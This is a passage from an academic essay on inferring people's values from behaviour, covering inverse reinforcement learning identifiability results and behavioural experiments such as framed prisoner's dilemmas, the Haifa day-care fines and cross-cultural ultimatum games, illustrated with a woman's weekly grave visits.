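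Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. The woman's visits to churchyards are therefore consistent with her wanting above all to be at sea, if she would visit churchyards whatever she wanted.

This matters little to the neighbour who only wants to predict her next visit, because every compatible pair gives the same prediction, but it matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf. *Regret* is the amount by which a course of action falls short of the best one available. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed earlier that if her reward function could be anything, then whatever an assistant does for her, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

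Results of this kind are common in machine learning and usually do little harm, because learners can prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the planner and the reward function, and consider three absurd pairs:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
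- She wants precisely whatever she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational about getting it.
- She hates precisely whatever she does at each moment, and is perfectly irrational.

The absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. Each one needs only a few lines of code beyond her policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

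The reversed signs remain possible for a similar reason. In the true account, the woman wants to visit her father. If we put a minus sign in front of her reward function and another inside the planner, the new pair describes a woman who wants to keep away but always acts against that wish. It produces exactly the same behaviour and is barely longer, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish the two accounts.

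These results depend somewhat on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true account was a single character long. They hold for languages that can briefly express operations such as changing a sign, as most can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They point out how much detail a full account of someone's biases would need, such as why an irrelevant number has more effect on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that people disagree about what is irrational, sometimes with their own earlier opinions. Even if the conjecture were false, a learner that found the true account and its mirror image equally likely would have no basis for choosing between them.

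People do distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make, and they often agree in these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone doesn't supply these assumptions. Everyone who uses the logistic rule with a positive β makes such an assumption.

A more interesting assumption might be that people regard what they make amends for as a lapse. On that assumption, the woman failed to do what she wanted if she misses a Sunday and goes on Monday instead, but not if she misses one because of flu and thinks no more about it. Without the assumption, Monday's visit is just one more action that a perverse enough planner could produce, and so is anything she says about her reasons, since talking is also behaviour.

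This is close to Davidson's view that an interpreter has to assume people are largely reasonable, and the theorem shows what happens if the interpreter doesn't assume it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem to Hume's argument that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison seems slightly off, because what the woman wants is a fact about her, even if we need assumptions to discover it. But if Davidson is right that we can't attribute wants to people without judging what it would be reasonable for them to do, "normative" is a good word for these assumptions. Psychologists have studied the assumptions people actually use by modelling our understanding of others as planning run in reverse, and some researchers hope to get the assumptions from language models.

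### When the model of behaviour is wrong

In practice, researchers assume a planner, and the assumption is never quite true of anyone. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how wrong the assumption can be before the learner reaches wrong conclusions, even with unlimited data. They examined the three most common models. In the *optimality* model, people always do what is best for them. In *Boltzmann rationality*, the general form of the logistic rule, people take better actions more often. In the *maximum causal entropy* model, people pursue reward but also put some value on keeping their choices random.

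Skalse and Abate used two standards for a learned reward function. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The optimality model tolerates no error by either standard. By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model finds the correct best policies however people actually choose, as long as they sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. By the stronger standard, it can be wrong only about β. The maximum entropy model falls between the other two.

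So the neighbour could be quite wrong about how the woman decides and still be right that visiting is better for her than staying at home, because she usually visits, but he couldn't trust the figure of 2.2. The guarantee fails for people who usually choose the option that is worse for them. If she would like to go every week but puts it off until dark on most Sundays, a learner using the Boltzmann model will conclude that she prefers to stay in.

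None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong view of what people's actions lead to. Suppose that in autumn the woman can plant bulbs on the grave, which takes effort she values at −1, and have flowers in spring. She plants them 55 per cent of the time, so by the logistic rule, with β at 1, the flowers are worth about 1.2 to her in autumn. If she values things six months away half as much as things now, the flowers will be worth 2.4 to her in spring. But a researcher who assumes she values them nine-tenths as much will estimate their spring value at 1.33. An assistant that combined this estimate with her real discount factor would value the flowers at 0.67 in autumn, which is too little to outweigh the effort, so it would advise her not to plant the bulbs.

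Skalse and Abate found this result surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. They admit that their standard is strict, because it requires the optimal policies to be exactly right. They expect that a nearly right discount factor would give a nearly right reward function, but they left that question for later work.

### What new environments and extra restrictions add

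Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing behaviour in two environments can be enough to determine a reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this result that is easier to check.

In a single environment, whatever values are assigned to the states, some reward function fits the observed behaviour. A second environment, where the same actions have different consequences, adds a second set of unknown values. But the reward function must be the same in both, which gives an equation for every action in every state. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues test for this with a matrix built from the two environments' discount factors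 and transition probabilities. The reward function is identifiable up to that constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent equations.

The locked churchyard is a second environment in this sense, because a woman who values being at the grave would act differently there from one who values setting out. Observing two people with different discount factors in a single environment can sometimes distinguish between reward functions too. Restricting the reward function to a weighted sum of a few given features also helps, since only the weights are then unknown.

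Rolland and colleagues also prove that the reward function sometimes can't be identified, however many people are observed in however many environments. This happens when the states include a variable, such as the weather, that neither people's actions nor anything else in the model can affect. For example, if wet Sundays make the woman equally miserable whether she goes out or stays in, her misery never affects which she chooses.

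Her father's death, like the weather, is something she can't change, so her choices can only show how much difference visiting makes. They can't show how much she minds that he is dead, which may be the most important fact about her Sundays.

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models, their counterpart to IRL, have relied more on restrictive assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, they often assume that people's beliefs about the future match the real probabilities and that the discount factor is known. They then either give the reward function a formula with only a few unknown weights or assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. Knowing one reward per state is just enough for the observed choices to determine the others.

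Lee and colleagues used such an assumption in a 2026 study of people who read fiction in paid instalments. They set the reward for giving up on a story at zero, estimated what reading each episode was worth to readers, and simulated other ways of charging for episodes. Assumptions about rewards can also help researchers infer what people believe. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used the players' choice of serves to infer how the players thought each serve affected their chances.

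Rawat and Rust warn that assuming a reward for one action is "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption still fits the behaviour perfectly. For the woman, an economist would probably set the reward for staying at home at zero, which makes visiting worth 2.2. That seems about right if she goes because she feels close to her father there. If she goes because she promised, it would be more accurate to give visiting zero and staying at home −2.2, since keeping the promise is only what she owes him and breaking it would be wrong. Setting either number to zero means choosing between these descriptions before looking at the data. For some purposes this does no harm, since certain predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour.

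Engineers make similar assumptions. Justin Fu and colleagues trained programs to control a simulated four-legged robot from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. A program that had learned by imitation failed completely, but one that had learned a reward function used it to learn to crawl. To prove that their method recovers the true reward function, they assume that rewards depend on states and not on actions. That assumption would imply that the woman values being at the grave rather than setting out, but only because it rules out rewards for actions such as setting out.

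All the results about several environments assume that the reward function stays the same from one to the next. This is reasonable when the change is a locked gate. But suppose the woman moves her father's remains to a town where families visit their dead once a year. If Taylor is right that acts get their meaning from the alternatives around them, a weekly visit there is a different act, and she may no longer want to make it. The learner would then be combining data from two different reward functions, and the one it infers might not describe her in either place.

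### Norms and the choice of states

Suppose the learner could always identify the woman's reward function when it was among the candidates. That would solve the problem of identification, but not necessarily the problem of representation, which arises when her reward function isn't among the candidates. A learner with no feature for promises could watch her in a hundred environments and learn only very accurate weights for the weather and the length of the walk.

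If the learner has such a feature, and her behaviour before and after the letter shows that it has most of the weight in her reward function, then the learner has found out something about why she goes. This is real progress. But the feature may be only an on/off variable that the letter switched off. To treat it as a promise, the learner would also need to expect that breaking it calls for amends, that only her father could release her from it, and that flu is an excuse.

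Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, raise a related objection to using IRL to teach machines ethics. They argue that when we judge an action, we consider the person's intentions and reasons, the norms that apply, and what the person would have done in other circumstances. One person may respond to a patient in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding the patient's hand, though both are following the same norm. Someone standing in a queue could explain why by saying that they want a ticket or by describing how queues work. Arnold and colleagues doubt that a preference-tracking program could give either explanation.

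Arnold and colleagues also describe a simulated shopper with $50, who can buy a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to it, or steal it. Getting caught carries a penalty of 100, so stealing has a higher expected value than buying when the chance of getting caught is below 30 per cent. They conclude that a program which learned from such shoppers would learn to steal. Applied to people, the program would infer the same reward function for a thief who was ashamed and one who wasn't, provided that they stole equally often.

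Their most precise argument is about norms that depend on the past. Suppose the woman's parents are buried in different churchyards, and she alternates between their graves each Sunday. The learner has one state, "Sunday", and two actions, visiting her mother's grave or her father's. Any reward function on that state either favours one parent, so the best policy is to visit that parent every week, or values both visits equally, so any pattern of visits is optimal. The learner will see that she goes to each grave half the time and conclude that she doesn't mind which she visits, when in fact she would mind very much if she went to the same one two weeks running.

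We can fix this by adding last week's visit to the description of the state. But Arnold and colleagues point out that allowing for every conceivable norm would require each state to contain the person's whole history. She would then never be in the same state twice, and nothing the learner found out about one Sunday would apply to another. Someone therefore has to decide, outside IRL, which parts of the past matter morally. Arnold and colleagues propose writing norms down explicitly in a logic that can express "always" and "next", and having the machine pursue rewards only in ways that comply with the norms as far as possible.

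This is a good argument that IRL depends on the choice of states, but it doesn't rule out a learned reward function that could express a norm. A program that built its own summary of the past would probably include last week's visit, because that visit predicts this week's so well. The program might have more trouble with something that happened only once, such as a deathbed promise.

### Values that explain other values

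A utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and that she values not having flu, but not that she values the vaccination because she doesn't want flu. De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives this example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* and proposes that machines should infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour.

He suggests calculating the value of an outcome o as

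V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

where r(o) is the value the person gives to o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value she gets from x. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and good health a value of 0. She thinks that she has a 30 per cent chance of catching flu without the vaccine and a 10 per cent chance with it. Her expected loss falls from 3 to 1, so the vaccination is worth 2 to her, even if she gets nothing out of the injection itself.

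This allows a learner to predict what people want in situations they have never been in. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things that nearly everyone values. He argues that a machine could use the same reasoning to infer how people feel about catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

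The proposal partly represents why the woman visits. If she goes for her reputation, the visit's value comes from its effect on what the neighbours think, and it would have none on a Sunday when they were all away. If she goes because it comforts her, its value comes from the comfort. A diagram of causes can distinguish these explanations, which a single figure of 2.2 can't. But different diagrams can produce the same 2.2, so the learner needs some information about her beliefs to find out which diagram is hers. De Font-Reaulx offers a philosophical argument and reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well a program could do this.

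The promise is harder to treat this way. A vaccination makes flu less likely, but going to the grave is itself keeping the promise, not a cause of it. We can still draw an arrow from "visit" to "promise kept" with a probability of 1, and the arithmetic will be correct. But the learner can't work out from facts about causes whether getting only as far as the churchyard gate counts.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that names the parts of a reward function. In its example, a driver cares about efficiency and sustainability. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability for this driver, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway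 route −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is slower.

The program first learns how to score routes on each value, then uses a driver's choices to learn how much weight that driver gives to each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

The drivers' choices supply only the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that someone has already listed the values, and that experts have compared examples and judged which does better on each value. In the churchyard case, people who understood the village would have to compare Sundays for faithfulness, knowing that the gate doesn't count and that harvest is an excuse. The program could then learn from the woman's choices how much faithfulness mattered to her compared with, say, a quiet afternoon. If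 two values always went together, the program would have the same trouble as with grief and the promise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention that correlations between values made the road network harder. The weights also depend on the units, so "twice as important" would mean something different if the program measured journeys in minutes instead of hours.

Named values at least give results in terms that the woman and her sister could recognise and argue with. But the method assumes that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, since some people take fairness to mean balanced give and take and others an equal share of the work. Suppose the woman comes to think that ten years of Sundays are enough, and her sister disagrees. The program would report that the woman cares less about faithfulness, when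 she may care just as much but have a different idea of what it requires.

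## Experiments on meaning, choice and inference

A program that learns someone's reward function by watching them in several situations usually has to assume that they want the same things in each situation. Experimenters can test that assumption by changing what the situation means to the people in it while keeping the money at stake the same, or nearly so. They can also show people a stranger's movements and ask what the stranger was trying to do, which tests how much of a person's purpose an observer can work out by watching.

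### One game with two names

In *The Name of the Game*, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had 48 male Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. Two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Half the students heard the game called the "Community Game" and half the "Wall Street Game". About 67 per cent cooperated in the Community Game and 33 per cent in the Wall Street Game. The name affected cooperation in the first round and over all seven rounds together.

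The experimenters also asked residential assistants, who knew the students from their dormitories, to say who was likely to cooperate. Their opinions did not help predict what the students did. Instructors' predictions were no more useful in an experiment with trainee pilots in the Israeli air force, who played the game under a Hebrew name suggesting either a commune or the stock exchange. In both experiments, according to Liberman and colleagues, the communal name raised cooperation in the first round by 30 percentage points or more. People who tried to predict the effect of the name put it at only 15 to 20 points.

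About 24 students played under each name, so the true difference at Stanford could be anywhere from under 10 points to about 60. The result from Israel makes it likely that there was some difference, but it doesn't show why the name mattered. The name could have changed how much the players cared about cheating each other, or what they expected the other person to do.

A made-up example shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Suppose two players who cooperate get £4 each and two who defect get £1 each. If only one defects, that player gets £6 and the other gets nothing. Suppose also that a player dislikes cheating a partner who cooperates, as much as she would dislike losing g pounds. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability p, then cooperating is worth 4p to her and defecting is worth (6 − g)p + (1 − p). She does better to cooperate when

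p(g − 1) > 1.

If p is 0.4 and g is 3, the left-hand side is 0.8 and she defects. The word "Community" might make her expect better of her partner, raising p to 0.6 with g unchanged, or make her mind cheating more, raising g to 4 with p unchanged. Either change brings the left-hand side to 1.2, so she cooperates, and her preference for cooperating is equally strong in both cases.

Economists have changed the game to test whether its name affects how much players care about cooperating or what they expect each other to do. In one experiment, the name "Community Game" again produced more cooperation than "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when only one player controlled her own move, and when the players moved in turn, so that the second knew what the first had done. If the name had made people care more about cooperating, it should still have had an effect in these versions. This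 is good evidence that the name mainly changed players' expectations. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* supports this conclusion, reporting that the labels in the 2004 experiment also seemed to affect what players believed about each other.

A game's name doesn't always have the same effect. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024) studied games in which one player contributes money before the others. They found the lowest contributions when they called the game "Community" and the players "first movers". An earlier version, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), reported higher contributions under "Wall Street" than under "Community", but the difference disappeared after accounting for players' beliefs. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, which used another set of games about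 contributing to a common fund, found that framing had mixed effects and that both preferences and beliefs helped predict how much people gave.

So the Stanford result is weaker evidence than it might appear for the idea that meaning changes what people want. A model could give every student the same reward function under both names and let only p vary. That would fit Thoma's version of revealed preference, which already lets economists account for beliefs.

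But the players could form these expectations only because they knew what a community was and knew that their partners did too. This is close to what Taylor calls a common meaning. A learner given only payoffs and moves would treat both versions as the same game, much as the learner with no feature for the promise treated all Sundays alike.

### Fines for late parents

The economists Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, did change the payoffs, but people responded in the opposite way to what most economists would expect. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. The contract didn't mention any penalty. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than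 ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they withdrew the fine without explanation.

The average number of late pickups per centre each week was:

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The centres that introduced a fine had about 34 children each and opened five days a week, so late pickups rose from roughly one in twenty to one in ten. An economist who had used the first four weeks, before the fine, to estimate how much parents valued punctuality would have predicted that lateness would fall.

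The first of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents didn't know what a manager would do if they were late too often. She might have told them to take their child elsewhere. When she introduced a small fine instead, they concluded that this was the worst that could happen. Lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks, as if parents were testing the centre's reaction. Withdrawing the fine gave them no reason to start worrying again.

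The other explanation is that the fine changed what it meant to be late. A teacher who stayed behind for nothing was doing the parents a favour, and decent people don't take advantage of a favour. Once there was a fine, parents could think of the extra care as a service they were buying at a low price. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so half an hour of care cost about the same from a teacher as from a babysitter. This explanation fits the last four weeks less well, because the teachers were again staying for nothing and the parents kept coming late. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest an additional norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", but concede they can't refute either explanation.

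The weekly counts of late pickups fit both explanations, but the two imply very different things about what parents value. If the fine only gave parents information, they wanted the same things throughout, and a learner could represent the change as parents lowering their estimate of the risk of expulsion. If the fine turned a favour into a purchase, a late pickup in June was a different act from one in January.

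Gneezy and Rustichini support the idea that a small payment is different from no payment with another experiment. They paid people 60 shekels to take part in a study and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. They also promised some of them money for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised no extra money. The threat of expulsion can't explain this result, but the tiny reward might have suggested to people that their answers weren't worth much effort.

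### When fines work

The economist Ariel Rubinstein didn't believe the day-care result. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaint that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results without enough criticism. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) ran the study again in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, using some of his suggestions and arranging for him to be able to call the managers. They again used ten centres, six of them with a fine, but this time recorded each family separately. Lateness rose under the fine, and rose further after it ended. The families who had been late most often at the start showed the largest increase.

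This makes it harder to dismiss the original finding as an accident, but both studies come from the same researchers, country and type of day-care centre. Fines have worked elsewhere. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, describe Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began to fine parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 after-school centres. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

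Deschamps and Pénin attribute the difference to how the town designed and explained the fine. Parents helped design it in a working group. The town justified it by describing the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not the cost. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. At the council meeting that adopted the fine, the mayor complained of a parent who had been seen shopping at the supermarket, then arrived an hour late and didn't apologise. He seems to have been more annoyed by the missing apology than by the lateness.

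Either of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations would fit this. Parents threatened with exclusion knew that the fine was not the worst that could happen, and the talk about the staff made it harder to regard the fine as a price. The comparison has other weaknesses. The town introduced the fine everywhere at once, so there were no unfined centres to compare, and its parents had been late for only about 0.6 per cent of pickups before the fine, far less often than in Haifa.

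Other researchers have presented the day-care situation to people online as a story. Their respondents said a fine would make them late less often, and went back to their original answers when the fine ended. This is weak evidence against the Haifa result, since people are not very good at predicting this kind of effect. For example, people underestimated the effect of a name on the prisoner's dilemma by about half.

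A laboratory experiment comes closer to testing the idea that a fine becomes a price. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some people faced no fine, some a low fine and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. Any fine went to the partner. On average, people performed equally well under all three arrangements, but those whom the experimenters had classified as selfish did better under a fine, while those classified as pro-social did worse.

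Concern for how much money each person ends up with does not easily explain the pro-social group's behaviour. Suppose someone values a pound for her partner at w times a pound for herself. A fine of f paid to the partner then makes breaking the agreement less attractive by f(1 − w). If she cares more about her own money than her partner's, the fine should still discourage her a little. It had the opposite effect on this group, which suggests that paying made them feel entitled to break the agreement.

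Kornhauser and colleagues then had people pay the fine to the experimenter instead, so they could no longer see it as compensating the partner. Pro-social people then kept the agreement more often. Kornhauser and colleagues take this as causal evidence for their explanation, but there is a simpler explanation. Breaking the agreement still meant paying the full fine, but the partner no longer received it, so ordinary concern for the partner would have had much the same effect. The worse performance when the fine went to the partner is better evidence that the payment's meaning had changed.

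Putting a price on an action doesn't always encourage it, either. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, let people take money from another player and imposed the same penalty either as a fee beforehand or as a fine afterwards. The fee reduced the total amount taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. One might have expected the fee to do worse, on the simplest version of "a fine is a price". People also paid the two penalties at different times, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their names.

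### Games in fifteen societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues, reports the results of economists' games played in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. People in these societies often had to decide for themselves what sort of occasion a game was, without the names and notices that students and parents in Haifa had as a guide.

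The researchers used the *ultimatum game* in nearly all of the societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, typically worth a day's wages or more, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru, who almost never refused even low offers, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

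Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half of the money, and the other players often turned it down. Henrich and colleagues explain that in these societies, accepting a gift creates an obligation to repay it whenever the giver chooses, and a large gift puts the recipient in a subordinate position. On this account, someone who refused 70 per cent of the money was avoiding a debt. In a second round of games, published in 2006, people in several societies again refused offers of more than half.

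The anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a game among the Orma, herders in Kenya, in which people could keep their money or put some into a common fund, which she increased and shared out equally. The Orma recognised it as similar to a *harambee*, a collection villages hold to pay for something like a school, and called it the harambee game. They contributed 58 per cent of their money on average. Wealthier Orma give more to a real harambee, and they also gave more in the game. Wealth made no such difference in the ultimatum game, which didn't remind people of any local custom.

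The Orma result is more convincing because the custom explains who gave most as well as the high average. But researchers who already knew these societies proposed both explanations after seeing the results. Nobody randomly assigned some Orma to play a game that had the same payoffs but didn't resemble a harambee. Each society often had only a few dozen players, and different fieldworkers ran the games. The comparison with a harambee may also have worked as the names did in the prisoner's dilemma, by leading people to expect others to contribute.

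### Inferring a goal from a path

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters knew what people were choosing between and had to explain why they chose as they did. Psychologists who study how we understand one another start at an earlier stage, with movements.

People do something like inverse reinforcement learning every day, according to Julian Jara-Ettinger. In *Theory of Mind as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), he reviews the idea that we have a rough model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. On this view, we run the model forwards to predict what someone will do and backwards to work out what they want. He treats this as a theory of how people think, and describes where existing learning programs perform worse than people.

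Suppose the neighbour sees the woman leave her house on a Sunday. He considers it equally likely that she is going to the churchyard or the shop. There is a fork in the road, and he thinks that someone going to the churchyard would take the left-hand path nine times in ten, but that someone going to the shop, for whom it is a longer way round, would take it three times in ten. She goes left. The probability that she is going to the churchyard is now

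0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

He knew nothing about her habits, but could work this out by assuming that people usually take sensible routes to where they are going. The calculation also needed a list of places she might be going.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested a model of this kind in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). They showed small groups of people recruited at MIT animations of a dot moving around a simple map with walls and three marked locations. The instructions described the dots as members of an intelligent alien species, each heading for some goal. When the dot had gone part of the way, people rated how likely it was to be heading for each location.

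In the first experiment, the best version of the model matched people's average ratings with a correlation of about 0.98. This version allowed for the alien changing its goal along the way, which people readily assumed had happened when it doubled back. In a later experiment, where aliens might want to pass through one place on the way to another, a version with intermediate goals did better. A rule based only on the alien's direction of movement matched people's judgements less well.

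These results show that people can infer a goal from very little movement, and that they do it roughly as Jara-Ettinger describes. But the 0.98 measures agreement between the model and the people watching. It doesn't show that either was right about someone's purpose, since the aliens had no purposes except the ones the experimenters had drawn. The experimenters also gave the participants and the model the same three locations. Such a map could include the churchyard but not "keeping a promise".

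Even babies seem able to infer how much someone wants something. In 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-old infants a cartoon character that would jump a high wall to reach one friend but only a low wall to reach another. When the character then chose freely between them, the infants looked longer if it chose the friend it had made less effort to reach, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. Infants this young can hardly have learned to make this inference from local customs or from people's accounts of themselves. The experiment doesn't show whether they also understood why the character wanted to reach one friend more.

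### Recognising a message

Most of the goals in these experiments are places or objects. The boy in Ryle's example winks to communicate, and his wink works only if someone understands it. Observers who could infer only physical goals would miss winks.

Amanda Royka and colleagues tested whether people could recognise such movements in *People Infer Communicative Action through an Expectation for Efficient Communication* (2022). They started from the idea that we first try to explain a movement by its effect on the world, as when someone reaches towards a cup to pick it up. If a movement would be a poor way of achieving any physical goal, we may conclude that the person wants us to notice it. Repetition makes that intention clearer, because moving a hand from side to side six times and ending where it started wastes effort unless it is a signal.

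They built this idea into a model of goal inference and compared its predictions with people's judgements. They asked people to rate movements, choose between them and explain them in their own words. Participants in the United States and among the Tsimane', who live by farming and foraging in the Bolivian Amazon, tended to interpret movements as communicative when the model predicted they would.

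This is some of the best evidence that an observer can get beyond a thin description without knowing a group's customs. A stranger who saw the boy wink several times at his friend might well work out that it was a signal. The open-ended questions also improve on Baker's maps, because people could suggest communication themselves instead of picking it from a list.

Recognising that a movement is a message is only part of understanding it, though. The winker and the boy who parodied him were both communicating, and the parodist repeated and exaggerated the movement more. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know that winking was a signal in that group, and that the parodist was imitating it badly on purpose. Royka's participants didn't need to know the code, but they had bodies of their own and knew what people usually do with their hands. A program would need a model of ordinary movement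 before it could recognise that waving was a poor way to pick something up.

### Measuring people's social values

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, infer something closer to a value. They claim that people judge how generous and how envious others are, by degree, and that a model can recover these degrees from simple choices. They use *dictator games*, in which one person chooses between two ways of dividing money with another, who has no say. Each of the four payoffs can be any whole number from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games.

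In one version of their model, if the chooser gets x and the other person gets y, the value of an option to the chooser is

V_self·x^γ + V_other·y^γ − α·max(y − x, 0)^γ − β·max(x − y, 0)^γ

where V_self and V_other are the weights on each person's payoff, α measures dislike of being behind, β measures dislike of being ahead, and γ controls how quickly these grow with the amounts. Stanley and colleagues call α "envy" and β "guilt". An observer starts with a range of guesses about these numbers, and after each choice gives more weight to the ones that made the choice likely.

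An experiment tested whether people learn this way by having 83 participants watch four computer characters with preset values and predict their next choices. Suppose an option leaves a character 2 worse off but makes the other person 4 better off. A utilitarian character, which weights both people equally, takes it because −2 + 4 is positive, while a selfish one and a competitive one refuse. If the option instead costs the character 2 and the other person 4, only the competitive one of these three takes it, because it counts the other person's loss as a gain. A single choice often fitted several characters, so participants had to watch multiple choices to tell the characters apart. The model predicted participants' guesses better than the alternatives, which included more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into types.

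In further experiments with human choosers, Stanley and colleagues compared 526 possible formulas and settled on one with seven parameters. Most people cared about a stranger's payoff, but roughly nine times as much about their own. Choosers disliked being ahead more than being behind, although the people predicting their choices had expected the opposite.

Stanley and colleagues also tested the method on 945 simulated pairs. After 24 rounds, the observer's estimates of the chooser's generosity correlated at 0.886 with the true values. But the simulated choosers and observers valued payoffs in the same way, so this shows only that the method can find the right numbers when it already has the right kind of formula. Stanley and colleagues make a similar point, noting that an observer whose formula has no term for altruism, for example, will attribute concern for others to a dislike of inequality.

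The researchers leave intentions, reputation, reciprocity and social norms out of their formula so that they can study how people value outcomes. It may be harder to keep these out of a game. In the human experiments, the same people met repeatedly and could swap roles, so a chooser may have been repaying an earlier kindness. In 2007 the economist John List gave some players in a dictator game the option of taking a dollar from the other player, and the share who gave anything fell by about half. Giving nothing was no longer the meanest option, just as taking an apple isn't rude when it isn't the last one in the basket.

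We can apply the formula to the man in Papua New Guinea who refuses 70 per cent of the money. Suppose there are ten coins, he puts a weight of 1 on his own payoff and none on the other player's, and γ is 1. Accepting gives him 7 coins and a lead of 4, which is worth 7 − 4β, while refusing is worth 0. The model can therefore explain his refusal if β is more than 1.75, which it would interpret as extreme guilt about having more than other people.

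The estimate fits his choice but leads to a bad prediction. If a machine divided the coins at random, he would still be ahead by 4, so the model would predict that he refuses. But if he was worried about being in debt to the other player, he would have no reason to refuse coins from a machine. An experimenter who suspected this could test it by running the game with the machine, but a more precise estimate of β wouldn't give them a reason to suspect it.

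### What a decisive experiment would vary

Observers in both groups of experiments had a good deal of help. Baker's participants had three locations to choose from, Stanley's model had a short list of motives, and Henrich and colleagues had fieldworkers who knew what a gift meant. Royka and colleagues let people answer freely, but those people could still draw on what they knew as humans. We therefore don't know how much of the observers' success came from what they saw and how much from what they already knew.

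People often misreport their reasons, so an experimenter needs a way to know what an act means without relying on the actor's word. One way is to create the reason. Christoph Vanberg did something like this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). He let people make promises to a partner in a game, then switched some of them to a new partner without telling the partners. The new partner might have received a similar promise from someone else. People who had made a promise treated their original partner better than a new partner who expected just as much. This suggests that they were keeping their word, not only trying to avoid disappointing someone.

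Researchers could ask volunteers to water a stranger's plants every week. Some would promise the stranger to do it, while others would make no promise but know that their neighbours could see a list of who had come. The researchers could adjust a payment until both groups came nine weeks in ten, so that the record of visits was the same for both. The payments would have to be small enough not to become the main reason for coming.

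The observers would also have to differ. Some would get a list of possible reasons, and others would have to think of their own. Some would come from the volunteers' own town, and others from a place with different ideas about promises and reputation. Some could be programs, trained either on text in which people talk about promises or only on records of behaviour. Each observer could see either the visits alone or a fuller record, including what happened when someone missed a week. Comparing the observers' answers would show whether they failed because they saw too little or because they lacked the concept.

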